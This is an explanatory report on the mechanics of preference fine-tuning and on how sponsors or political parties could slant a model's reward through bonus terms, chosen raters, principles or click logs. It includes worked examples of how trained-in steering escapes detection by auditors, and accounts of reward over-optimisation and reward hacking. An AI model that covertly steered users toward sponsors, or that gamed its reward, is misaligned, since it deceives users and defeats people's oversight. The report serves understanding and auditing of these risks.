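# Using preference fine-tuning to make language models sell products or adopt political views: the mechanics and the risks

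## What is preference fine-tuning?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in making an AI assistant. A language model, a program that writes text by giving a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, first learns from a very large body of writing. Developers then collect pairs of answers to the same question, mark the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model to make answers like it more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the term for a family of methods. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), leaves out one of RLHF's steps.

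Developers usually rate answers on how helpful and accurate they are. The training would run the same way if a company chose the answers that sell its product, or a political party chose the answers that favour its programme.

Suppose someone with $200 to spend asks an assistant which headphones to buy for long flights. Answer A recommends headphones from a company that pays the assistant's developer. It praises their noise cancelling and battery life and mentions no other brand. Answer B compares several brands and recommends a cheaper rival. Both answers are fluent and polite, and every sentence in both is true.

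### The stages of training

In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. This text includes independent reviews of headphones and a great deal of advertising copy, so after this stage the model can produce something like either A or B. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the later stages as selecting from this wide range. They write that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but that nobody wants it to assert the misconception half of the time.

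The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) put OpenAI's GPT-3 through SFT and then RLHF, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They used about 13,000 prompts for SFT and paid about 40 contractors to act as judges. A developer who wanted answers like A could stop after SFT, but would have to supply a set of similar answers as examples.

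The comparison stage is less demanding for labellers because they only have to recognise the better answer. For each prompt, the InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so some 33,000 prompts produced many times that number of pairs. In earlier work at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first asked labellers for scores from 1 to 10 (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). The scores drifted as training went on, and two good labellers would often use the scale differently. Comparisons avoid most of these problems, but they record almost none of the labeller's reasoning. For the headphones question, the rest of the training uses only the labeller's choice of A or B.

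Next the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those clicks. It is a language model whose final layer they have replaced so that it returns a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer. The usual link between numbers and clicks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

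Here $r(A)$ is the reward for answer A, and the left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers A to B. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of one point gives it about 73%, and a lead of three points gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$.

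The reward for an answer is meaningful only relative to the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that adding the same constant to all of these rewards leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A high $r(A)$ therefore means that these judges tend to prefer A to the alternatives, not that A is good advice. The reward also predicts their choices fairly roughly. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted about 72% of the choices of labellers whose judgements were used in training, and about 70% of the choices of labellers held out for testing. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

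In the last stage, optimisation, the model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the scores. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this, on 31,000 prompts. These needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers in place of human judges. SFT and RLHF together took under 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3, yet labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

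### The objective and its solution

If reward were the only aim, the model would chase it into odd places. RLHF therefore sets a cost against it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big] \Big]$$

In words:

- $x$ is a prompt from the training collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is an answer to it.
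- $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, the model as it stood before preference training, usually straight after SFT.
- $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, so the first term is the average reward of the model's own answers.
- $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over those answers. It is zero while the two models agree and grows as the trained model comes to favour answers that the reference model would seldom give.
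- $\beta$ is the price of each unit of that divergence. A small $\beta$ allows large changes.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty, using a classifier of product reviews instead of human judges to reward cheerful continuations of a story. The model produced incoherent text that included the phrase "easily easily easily". The classifier scored this text highly because it had not been trained on anything like it and had no basis for giving it a low score.

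The objective has an exact solution. Take a single prompt and treat the probabilities of all possible answers as unknowns that must add up to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability is zero:

$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier that enforces the sum. Both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every answer, so the logarithm must equal $r(x,y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Exponentiating gives

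$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one again. For the headphones, $Z(x)$ drops out of the comparison between the two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

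Preference fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the sponsor's answer by a factor that depends only on the reward gap and $\beta$. When $\beta$ is very large, the factor is close to one and the model hardly changes. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the highest-scoring answer gets all the probability. An answer to which the reference model gives zero probability stays impossible, however high its reward. Zhao notes that language models rarely give a probability of exactly zero, though the probability of a whole answer can be astronomically small. Presumably, a brand that came on the market after pre-training would have to be introduced another way, such as through SFT, before preference training could do much to promote it.

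Real training only approximates this solution. Ziegler and colleagues tested a reward simple enough that they could compute the ideal answer. They found a clear gap between the trained model and that ideal after two million practice continuations, but longer training closed most of it.

### DPO: the same solution from the pairs alone

DPO rests on reading the solution backwards. Rafailov and colleagues took its logarithm and solved for the reward:

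$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains the model's own probabilities and no separate reward. Put into the loss for the reward model, it becomes a loss for the language model itself:

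$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ (the winner), the rejected one is $y_l$ (the loser), and $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model in training. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen answer is under this model than under the reference model. The second does the same for the rejected answer, and training widens the gap between the two logarithms. Each step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the model still ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one. Without this weighting, training could make the model's text incoherent.

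RLHF and DPO have the same solution in the ideal case, where the Bradley–Terry formula correctly describes the judges' choices and there are enough pairs. In practice their results can differ, because RLHF scores new answers as the model changes, while DPO, as Zhao observes, learns only from the existing pairs unless someone collects more. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF.

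DPO is convenient for developers because it requires only an ordinary training run and a file of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. In June 2025, OpenAI was selling this as a service to outside developers. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for those customers, lists control of a brand's voice among the good uses of DPO and gives the allowed range of $\beta$ as 0 to 2. It recommends starting at about 1, but its worked example uses 0.1, which allows much larger changes to the model.

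### Whose preference?

The DPO loss depends on a chosen answer, a rejected answer and a reference model. Like the Bradley–Terry formula and the RLHF objective, it has no term for who chose the answer or why. Training makes B more likely if a labeller who wants good advice picks it, and the same formulas make A more likely if the sponsor's marketing department does the labelling and picks A. The KL penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference model, but not in which direction.

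Ziegler and colleagues demonstrated this by accident. They were using RLHF and the judgements of human labellers to train a model to write positive continuations of stories when a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. The same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

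*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026) describes a deliberate reversal. The paper is mainly about reward models, which it compares with language models fine-tuned on the same data. An AI model wrote 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions, and reward models trained on them acquired a preference for harmful answers that carried over to general questions. The same procedure produced no such preference with a control set in which both answers gave sound medical advice and the label went to the politer one, so the difference came from the labels.

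Honest preference training also reflects the choices of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues list those who shaped InstructGPT: the labellers, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia; the researchers themselves, who wrote the labelling instructions and settled doubtful cases; and the OpenAI customers whose prompts they used. The researchers told labellers to reward modesty about what one knows, and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on questions with a plain answer. They also note that a customer may want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, "which is not necessarily what end-users want".

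The formulas work with preferences from any source, including a record of what people went on to buy. Honest labellers might notice that answer A is one-sided and reject it, but the preferences used in training don't have to come from them.

### Trained steering, prompted steering and advertisements

An operator can also make an assistant recommend a sponsor's headphones without fine-tuning it, for example by adding an instruction to the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's first message. This is prompted steering. It doesn't change the model's weights, and the bias disappears when the operator deletes the instruction. In trained steering, the bias is in the weights, so the model recommends the headphones without any instruction to do so.

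OpenAI's guide uses a harmless example to show how preference fine-tuning can give a model a tone that a company has chosen. An invented firm, Good Vibes Corp, wants its support assistant to sound enthusiastic. A model writes two replies to each customer question, one under a prompt that makes it an "outrageously friendly" agent of the firm and one under a prompt that makes it terse and unsympathetic. No person compares the replies, and the friendly one is always marked as preferred. Both are stored with a neutral prompt that merely calls the model a customer-support assistant. DPO then trains a model on 400 such pairs to give the friendly reply under the neutral prompt. The procedure would be the same if the first prompt had asked for praise of a particular pair of headphones.

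Unlike either of these, a separate advertisement leaves the model's answer alone. The user receives answer B as the model would have written it anyway, and a labelled box beside it shows the sponsor's headphones. The box may still influence the purchase, but it does not change the probabilities of A and B, which anyone can check by comparing answers with the box on and off.

Steering that is trained into a model is harder to detect from outside than an advertisement or a system prompt. Users can see an advertisement, and although they usually can't see a system prompt, an employee or auditor can read it. A bias in the weights leaves no such text. A single answer doesn't reveal it either, because preference training mostly shifts probability among answers that the reference model could already produce. A model without this bias might also recommend the sponsor's headphones, so the evidence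 is how often the trained model does so. To know that the rate has risen, an outsider needs the reference model, or at least a good estimate of how it would have answered, and companies that sell access to a finished assistant have no need to release either.

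## How does a seller's or a party's goal get into the reward, and how much does it change?

### Where a goal can enter

To train a reward model, the developer has to choose judges, tell them what to look for, and collect questions and answers for them to compare. A seller or political party that controls any of these choices can shift the reward. Most of these choices can also shift it by accident.

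Adding a term to the reward is the only route that always requires intent, because somebody has to write the term. The developer adds a bonus to the score of every answer that recommends the sponsor's headphones. A reward built at Alibaba similarly includes advertisers' bids. Raters can still judge helpfulness honestly and may never learn of the bonus, because the program adds it after they finish.

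A party could hire its own members as raters. A developer who intends no bias might still recruit through one agency in one country and end up with raters whose views many users don't share. Written guidelines also affect the labels, whoever the raters are. Telling raters to prefer answers that name a partner brand is plainly deliberate, but even a neutral-sounding instruction to mark down extreme positions requires someone to decide which positions are extreme.

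Developers can also have a language model judge responses using a list of principles. This makes it easy to slant the labels deliberately, because editing one principle can change thousands of them and there is no human rater to object. The judge model may have biases from its own training that the principles don't mention.

The choice of questions can slant the reward even when raters label every answer honestly. Suppose the sponsor's headphones have the best noise cancelling but poor battery life. If most of the training questions are about noise on aeroplanes, fair-minded raters will usually pick the sponsor, and the reward model may learn that the brand name predicts a win. It could then give the brand a high score on questions about battery life as well. If the rejected answers are all obviously bad, the reward model may learn only coarse distinctions, as Zhao points out. The sponsor's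 answer could then earn a high score without being compared with a good alternative. A developer could create this slant on purpose, but it could also arise because the questions come from people who already use the product.

A company can replace the judges with logs of what users clicked on, what they bought or how long they stayed. A company that trains on purchases presumably wants more sales, but it may not intend to give bad advice or favour any brand. People click on familiar names and exciting headlines, and the logs don't show whether someone who bought headphones still liked them a month later.

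### A sponsor's bonus

Suppose a model recommends brand A in 20% of its answers to a question about headphones before preference training, and a rival in the other 80%. Raters find the answers recommending A slightly less helpful, so the reward model scores them 0.1 lower. The developer sets $\beta$ to 0.1.

The odds of recommending A start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. At the optimum, training on helpfulness alone multiplies them by $\exp(-0.1/0.1)$, about 0.37. The new odds are 0.092, so the model recommends A about 8% of the time.

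Now the sponsor pays for a bonus of 0.2 on every answer that recommends A. The reward gap changes from −0.1 to +0.1. The odds become $0.25 \times \exp(0.1/0.1) = 0.68$, and the model recommends A about 40% of the time. Other values of $\beta$ give very different results:

| β | A's share, helpfulness only | A's share, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 65% |
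| 0.02 | 0.2% | 97% |

The sponsor's bonus is small. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters choose A in 47.5% of comparisons when it trails by 0.1 and in 52.5% when it leads by 0.1, so the bonus has the same effect as one rater in twenty switching to A.

A still smaller bonus could mislead an auditor. With a bonus of 0.05, A trails by 0.05 and the trained model recommends it 13% of the time. An auditor who had the reference model would see A's share fall from 20% to 13%, and might conclude that nobody had promoted it. To detect the promotion, the auditor would need to compare the 13% with the 8% that training on helpfulness alone would have produced, and an outsider would need the developer's data to repeat that training.

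The size of the KL divergence would not reveal the bonus either. Moving A from 20% to 40% produces a divergence of about 0.11 on questions about headphones and none on other questions. By comparison, generating two answers and keeping the one with the higher score produces about 0.19, according to a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They warn that a tiny but well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while the KL divergence stays small.

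### A shift among the raters

In the second example, the share of raters who prefer a slanted answer to a balanced one rises from 40% to 60%, and there is no bonus. If each rater has a firm preference, this means replacing one rater in five, or eight people in a team of 40, which is about the number OpenAI hired for InstructGPT.

A reward model that fits these choices exactly learns a gap equal to the logarithm of the odds:

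$$r(\text{slanted}) - r(\text{balanced}) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

where $s$ is the share of raters who prefer the slanted answer. The gap is −0.405 at 40% and +0.405 at 60%, so it moves by 0.81. At the optimum, the odds of the slanted answer rise by a factor of $\exp(0.81/\beta)$. This is about 2.25 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 3,300 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, a $\beta$ of 1 makes the trained model reproduce the raters' split, giving the slanted answer 40% of the time with the old team and 60% with the new one. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the same change of raters takes the slanted answer from under 2% to over 98%. The model then almost never gives the answer that 40% of the new team prefers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites work by Xiao and colleagues, who found that this kind of collapse, which is complete when there is no KL penalty,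 disproportionately affects groups with little representation in the preference data.

The reference model's lean also affects the result. According to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), a very lopsided reference model can lead the trained model to almost never give one of two answers. If the reference model gives a view 1% of the time and 60% of raters prefer that view, a model trained with a $\beta$ of 1 still gives it about 1.5% of the time.

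Real training stops short of these optima, partly because RLHF rewards only the answers that the model samples, and an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is seldom sampled. PPO also limits the size of each update, and developers often end a run before it converges. The reward model adds further error, because it estimates the gap of 0.81 from a limited number of noisy labels, most of them on other questions.

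Zhao notes that the DPO loss can keep widening the gap when nearly all the labels agree. In OpenAI's Good Vibes Corp example, the friendly reply won all 400 comparisons. No finite gap fits a perfect record exactly, so that run ends before the model reaches an optimum. The factor of 3,300 is therefore best read as an indication of the direction and strength of the training pressure, and a real run could end well below it.

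### Biases that nobody ordered

Accidental biases in reward models can be as large as the sponsor's bonus in the first example. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five stylistic features: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to contain more of it. Rewriting changes other things too, so they had the model rewrite the result to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair. Four open reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, scored the pairs, and three commercial language models also judged them.

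The reward models favoured the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. People liked lists too, so the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed with the majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. The AI judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

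The training data seems to be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. By the formula above, that corresponds to a reward gap of 0.18, close to the sponsor's 0.2, and at a $\beta$ of 0.1 it would multiply the odds of jargon by about six. This figure is rough, because raters may have liked those answers for other reasons. The reward models also relied on the features more than people did. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between a feature and the choice of answer, averaged across the five features, was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

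Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models by training them further on new pairs, in which the original chosen answer beat a rejected answer rewritten to contain more of the unwanted feature. After this training, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the original models had not favoured either more than people did and the correction overshot. The method also requires someone to identify the bias first, and a developer who doesn't suspect that a model favours one brand has no reason to write pairs against it.

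Reward models can also acquire a political lean by accident. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements for *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, written in a similar style. Three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

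Fulay and colleagues next tried to take subjective judgement out of the training. They removed the few political examples from four datasets and trained reward models of three sizes solely to score true answers above false ones. Left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of the 12 cases. A simple model of word patterns showed a similar lean on only one of the four datasets, so wording explains little of the result, and the cause is still unknown. Left-leaning statements did better on climate, energy and labour unions, while right-leaning ones did better on taxes. A language model wrote the political statements, and the researchers did not train an assistant on the rewards to see how much of the lean would carry over.

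Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the answers of 60 groups of Americans to 493 survey questions. Some reward models matched the public more closely than others, but they tended to rank the groups in the same order. For groups defined by political party, the average rank correlation between the models was 0.83. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and they matched people with more extreme ideologies poorly. Adding text to the prompt to steer the scores towards a particular group did not correct this.

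Two of the reward models that Elle tested, UltraRM and one from OpenAssistant, appear to be among the three that Fulay and colleagues found to lean left. Their results probably differ partly because Fulay and colleagues compared the scores of two opposing statements, while Elle compared the spread of scores across all the options in a survey question. Anyone reporting that a reward model leans left or right should therefore describe the test used.

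Some of a reward model's bias predates the preference data. A reward model starts out as a language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it keeps some of that model's values. They had 10 leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships. Members of the same team had earlier found that a Llama-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one to variants of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

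The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and even then a gap remained with reward models built on a third base model, Qwen. A company that builds on someone else's model may therefore inherit values that come from neither its raters nor its guidelines.

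A high benchmark score doesn't rule out such biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models and preference-trained language models for social stereotypes. The leading reward models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but favour those about gender and profession, so their average bias was near zero. Models with better benchmark scores avoided racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56) but, if anything, gender stereotypes less (−0.37). A single figure for political lean could mislead in the same way, since a left lean on climate and a right lean on taxes would partly cancel out.

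### When the score rises and the quality falls

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward after the quality it is meant to measure has begun to fall. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates it with three possible answers. Two appear 49% of the time each and have true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears only 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4. The reward gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature that the rare answer has in abundance. The reward looks sound on ordinary output because it ranks the two common answers correctly. But the rare answer has the highest reward, so strong optimisation makes it common.

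Gao and colleagues measured the effect with a simulated judge, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters, and its score counted as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models, by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The score that they were optimising kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve

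$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

fitted the true score well. Here $d$ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores. The KL penalty, which is supposed to prevent this kind of damage, did no more than stop the model earlier on the same curve, though the researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

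In a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data allows a model to move. They found that the gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Beyond a $K$ of about $\log M$, further movement brings no reliable gain and risks over-optimisation. Data helps only slowly: doubling the useful divergence takes the square of the number of comparisons, for example a million instead of a thousand.

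Over-optimisation also occurs in DPO, which leaves out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' curve to DPO-type training, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning on an imperfect reward. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers changing from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal phrasing. In a check on 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while the reward rose.

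An imperfect reward doesn't always lead to such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. The effect depends on which answers the errors favour. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces over-optimisation mainly to errors among the highest-scoring answers, since training makes those answers more common. Developers can collect new human judgements as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains with each round.

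These remedies are meant for accidental errors. If a party has chosen the raters, a larger reward model with more data will predict their choices, and so reproduce their slant, more accurately. It will not remove a sponsor's bonus either, because the bonus is part of the reward the developer intended. Over-optimisation can still hurt the sponsor. If the bonus counts mentions of the brand as a stand-in for sales, the model may learn to bring up the headphones in answers about cooking or tax returns, and users may stop taking its advice.

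## How have language models been trained on clicks and sales?

Meta and Alibaba have both used the click-through rate (CTR) to train language models that write advertising. An ad's CTR is the number of clicks on it divided by the number of times people saw it. Sales would be closer to what advertisers want, but most people who click on an ad don't buy the product, and researchers at Meta considered purchases too rare to give a clear signal.

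### Ad text on Facebook

In Meta's Text Generation tool, an advertiser types an ad text, a model suggests variations, and the advertiser selects up to five texts to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model called AdLlama for this tool.

They started with a small Llama 2 model trained with SFT on rewritten ads. A larger Llama model wrote some of these examples and contractors wrote the rest, following instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". This imitation model had learned what ads look like, but nothing about which ads people click on.

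That information came from an older tool, in which advertisers had tested several human-written versions of one ad. Its records contained many pairs of ads that had the same picture, title and target audience and differed only in their main text. In each pair, the text with the higher CTR became the chosen answer and the other the rejected one. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, which left about 7 million pairs. The comparison is imperfect because the older tool also showed the better-performing version more often, so the two texts may have reached somewhat different people.

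A reward model trained on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula picked the better text in about 57% of new pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and InstructGPT's reward models scored about 70% on human judgements. Noise in the labels probably explains part of the shortfall. If two texts have true CTRs of 3.1% and 3.3%, and 2,000 people see each one, the better text will record the higher CTR only about 64% of the time, assuming each view is an independent chance of a click. Even a perfect judge of advertising would therefore disagree with more than a third of such labels.

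The researchers then used PPO to train the imitation model to score highly on the reward model, with the usual KL penalty and a further penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the ad. They added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long. They also ran into over-optimisation, where the reward kept rising but the ads became repetitive or irrelevant after a certain number of steps. They used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human comparisons to decide which version of the model to keep.

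Meta tested AdLlama on Facebook for ten weeks, from February to April 2024. It randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to receive suggestions from either AdLlama or the imitation model, and they created about 640,000 ad variations. After adjusting for differences such as each advertiser's past CTR, industry and budget, the AdLlama group's CTR was 6.7% higher (p = 0.0296), equivalent to a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain.

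Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, 19.9 each instead of 16.8, for about the same number of ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations also make the rise in CTR harder to interpret, because Facebook's delivery system favours the variation that performs best and has more to choose from when an advertiser runs more of them. Some of the gain may have come from having more texts rather than better ones.

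The trial measured the number of clicks, views, ads and ad variations, but not whether the ads were accurate. The reward didn't account for accuracy either. If AdLlama had promised free delivery that the shop didn't offer, and people had clicked, the text would have earned a high reward. The main safeguard was the advertiser, who had to select each text before it ran. Advertisers know their products, but they also benefit from the clicks.

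### Product titles on Taobao

Meta's trial can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the click data, because the imitation model never saw any clicks. An experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping business, comes closer. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write product titles, using clicks from the same group of real shoppers.

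In their first attempt with DPO, the trained model's titles beat the existing human-written ones for only 41.2% of products. The researchers blamed noisy clicks, since most products had few views. In a separate check, DPO models trained on products with at most 100 views picked the better of two titles 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for models trained on products with more than 500 views.

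For the next attempt, they had the model imitate the style of successful titles for similar products. It wrote five titles for each of 200,000 products, and these ran beside the human-written titles for two weeks. Each new title that had a higher click-through rate than the human-written one was paired with it, with the new title as the chosen answer and the human-written title as the rejected answer. This produced 500,000 pairs.

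Chen and colleagues also changed the DPO loss to give a pair more weight when the new title had a larger lead in CTR, relative to the largest lead for that product. To check whether the lead was real, they repeated the test on a second group of shoppers and halved the pair's weight if the new title didn't win again. Some titles that had won the first test by chance therefore stayed in the data as chosen answers, even though they lost the second.

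They then tested five methods on a million other products:

| Method | Products where the new title won | Change in CTR against human titles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no training | 32.1% | −9.83% |
| Prompt with a successful title to imitate | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| SFT on the best title for each product | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| Ordinary DPO | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| Weighted DPO | 60.2% | +4.76% |

The SFT method in the third row is an example of rejection fine-tuning, in which a model writes several answers and then learns to imitate the one its audience preferred. SFT and DPO started from the same click data, but SFT produced a much smaller gain. One likely reason is that DPO also uses the rejected titles.

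After Taobao introduced the weighted method across the platform in late 2024, CTR was 1.11% higher than with human-written titles, and advertising revenue per thousand views was 1.02% higher. These gains were much smaller than in the test, and Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. They note that many of the human titles were long strings of keywords, so shoppers may have clicked on the new titles partly because they were easier to read. As at Meta, the reported results don't include a check of whether the text described the product accurately.

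### Advertisements inside the answer

AdLlama and the Taobao model write text for places where people expect advertising. Another team at Alibaba, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to put ads into its answers to users' questions in *LLM-Auction*. The model's prompt contained the user's question, a profile of the user and a list of 100 products, each with a bid, the amount its advertiser would pay for a click. The model had to answer the question and decide which products to recommend, if any.

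This approach combines prompted and trained steering. The prompt includes the products, the bids, and a statement that the model earns more when users click on ads with higher bids. The untrained model received the same information, but the bids had no meaningful effect on its choices. Training changed the model's weights so that it acts on the bids.

The reward for an answer $y$ is

$$R(y) = \sum_i b_i\,\hat f_i(y) \;-\; 10\,N(y)^2 \;-\; 500\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{format error}]$$

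where $b_i$ is the bid for product $i$ and $\hat f_i(y)$ is the predicted chance that the user clicks on it in this answer. $N(y)$ is the number of ads in the answer. The last term deducts 500 points if the model gets the format of an ad wrong.

Suppose the sponsor's headphones have a bid of 90 and a 60% chance of a click, while a cheaper rival has a bid of 10 and a 90% chance. An answer that advertises only the sponsor scores 54 − 10 = 44. An answer that advertises only the rival scores 9 − 10 = −1, which is worse than an answer with no ads, which scores 0. If the click chances stay the same, advertising both scores 63 − 40 = 23. Advertising only the sponsor therefore scores highest, even though the user would be more likely to click on the rival.

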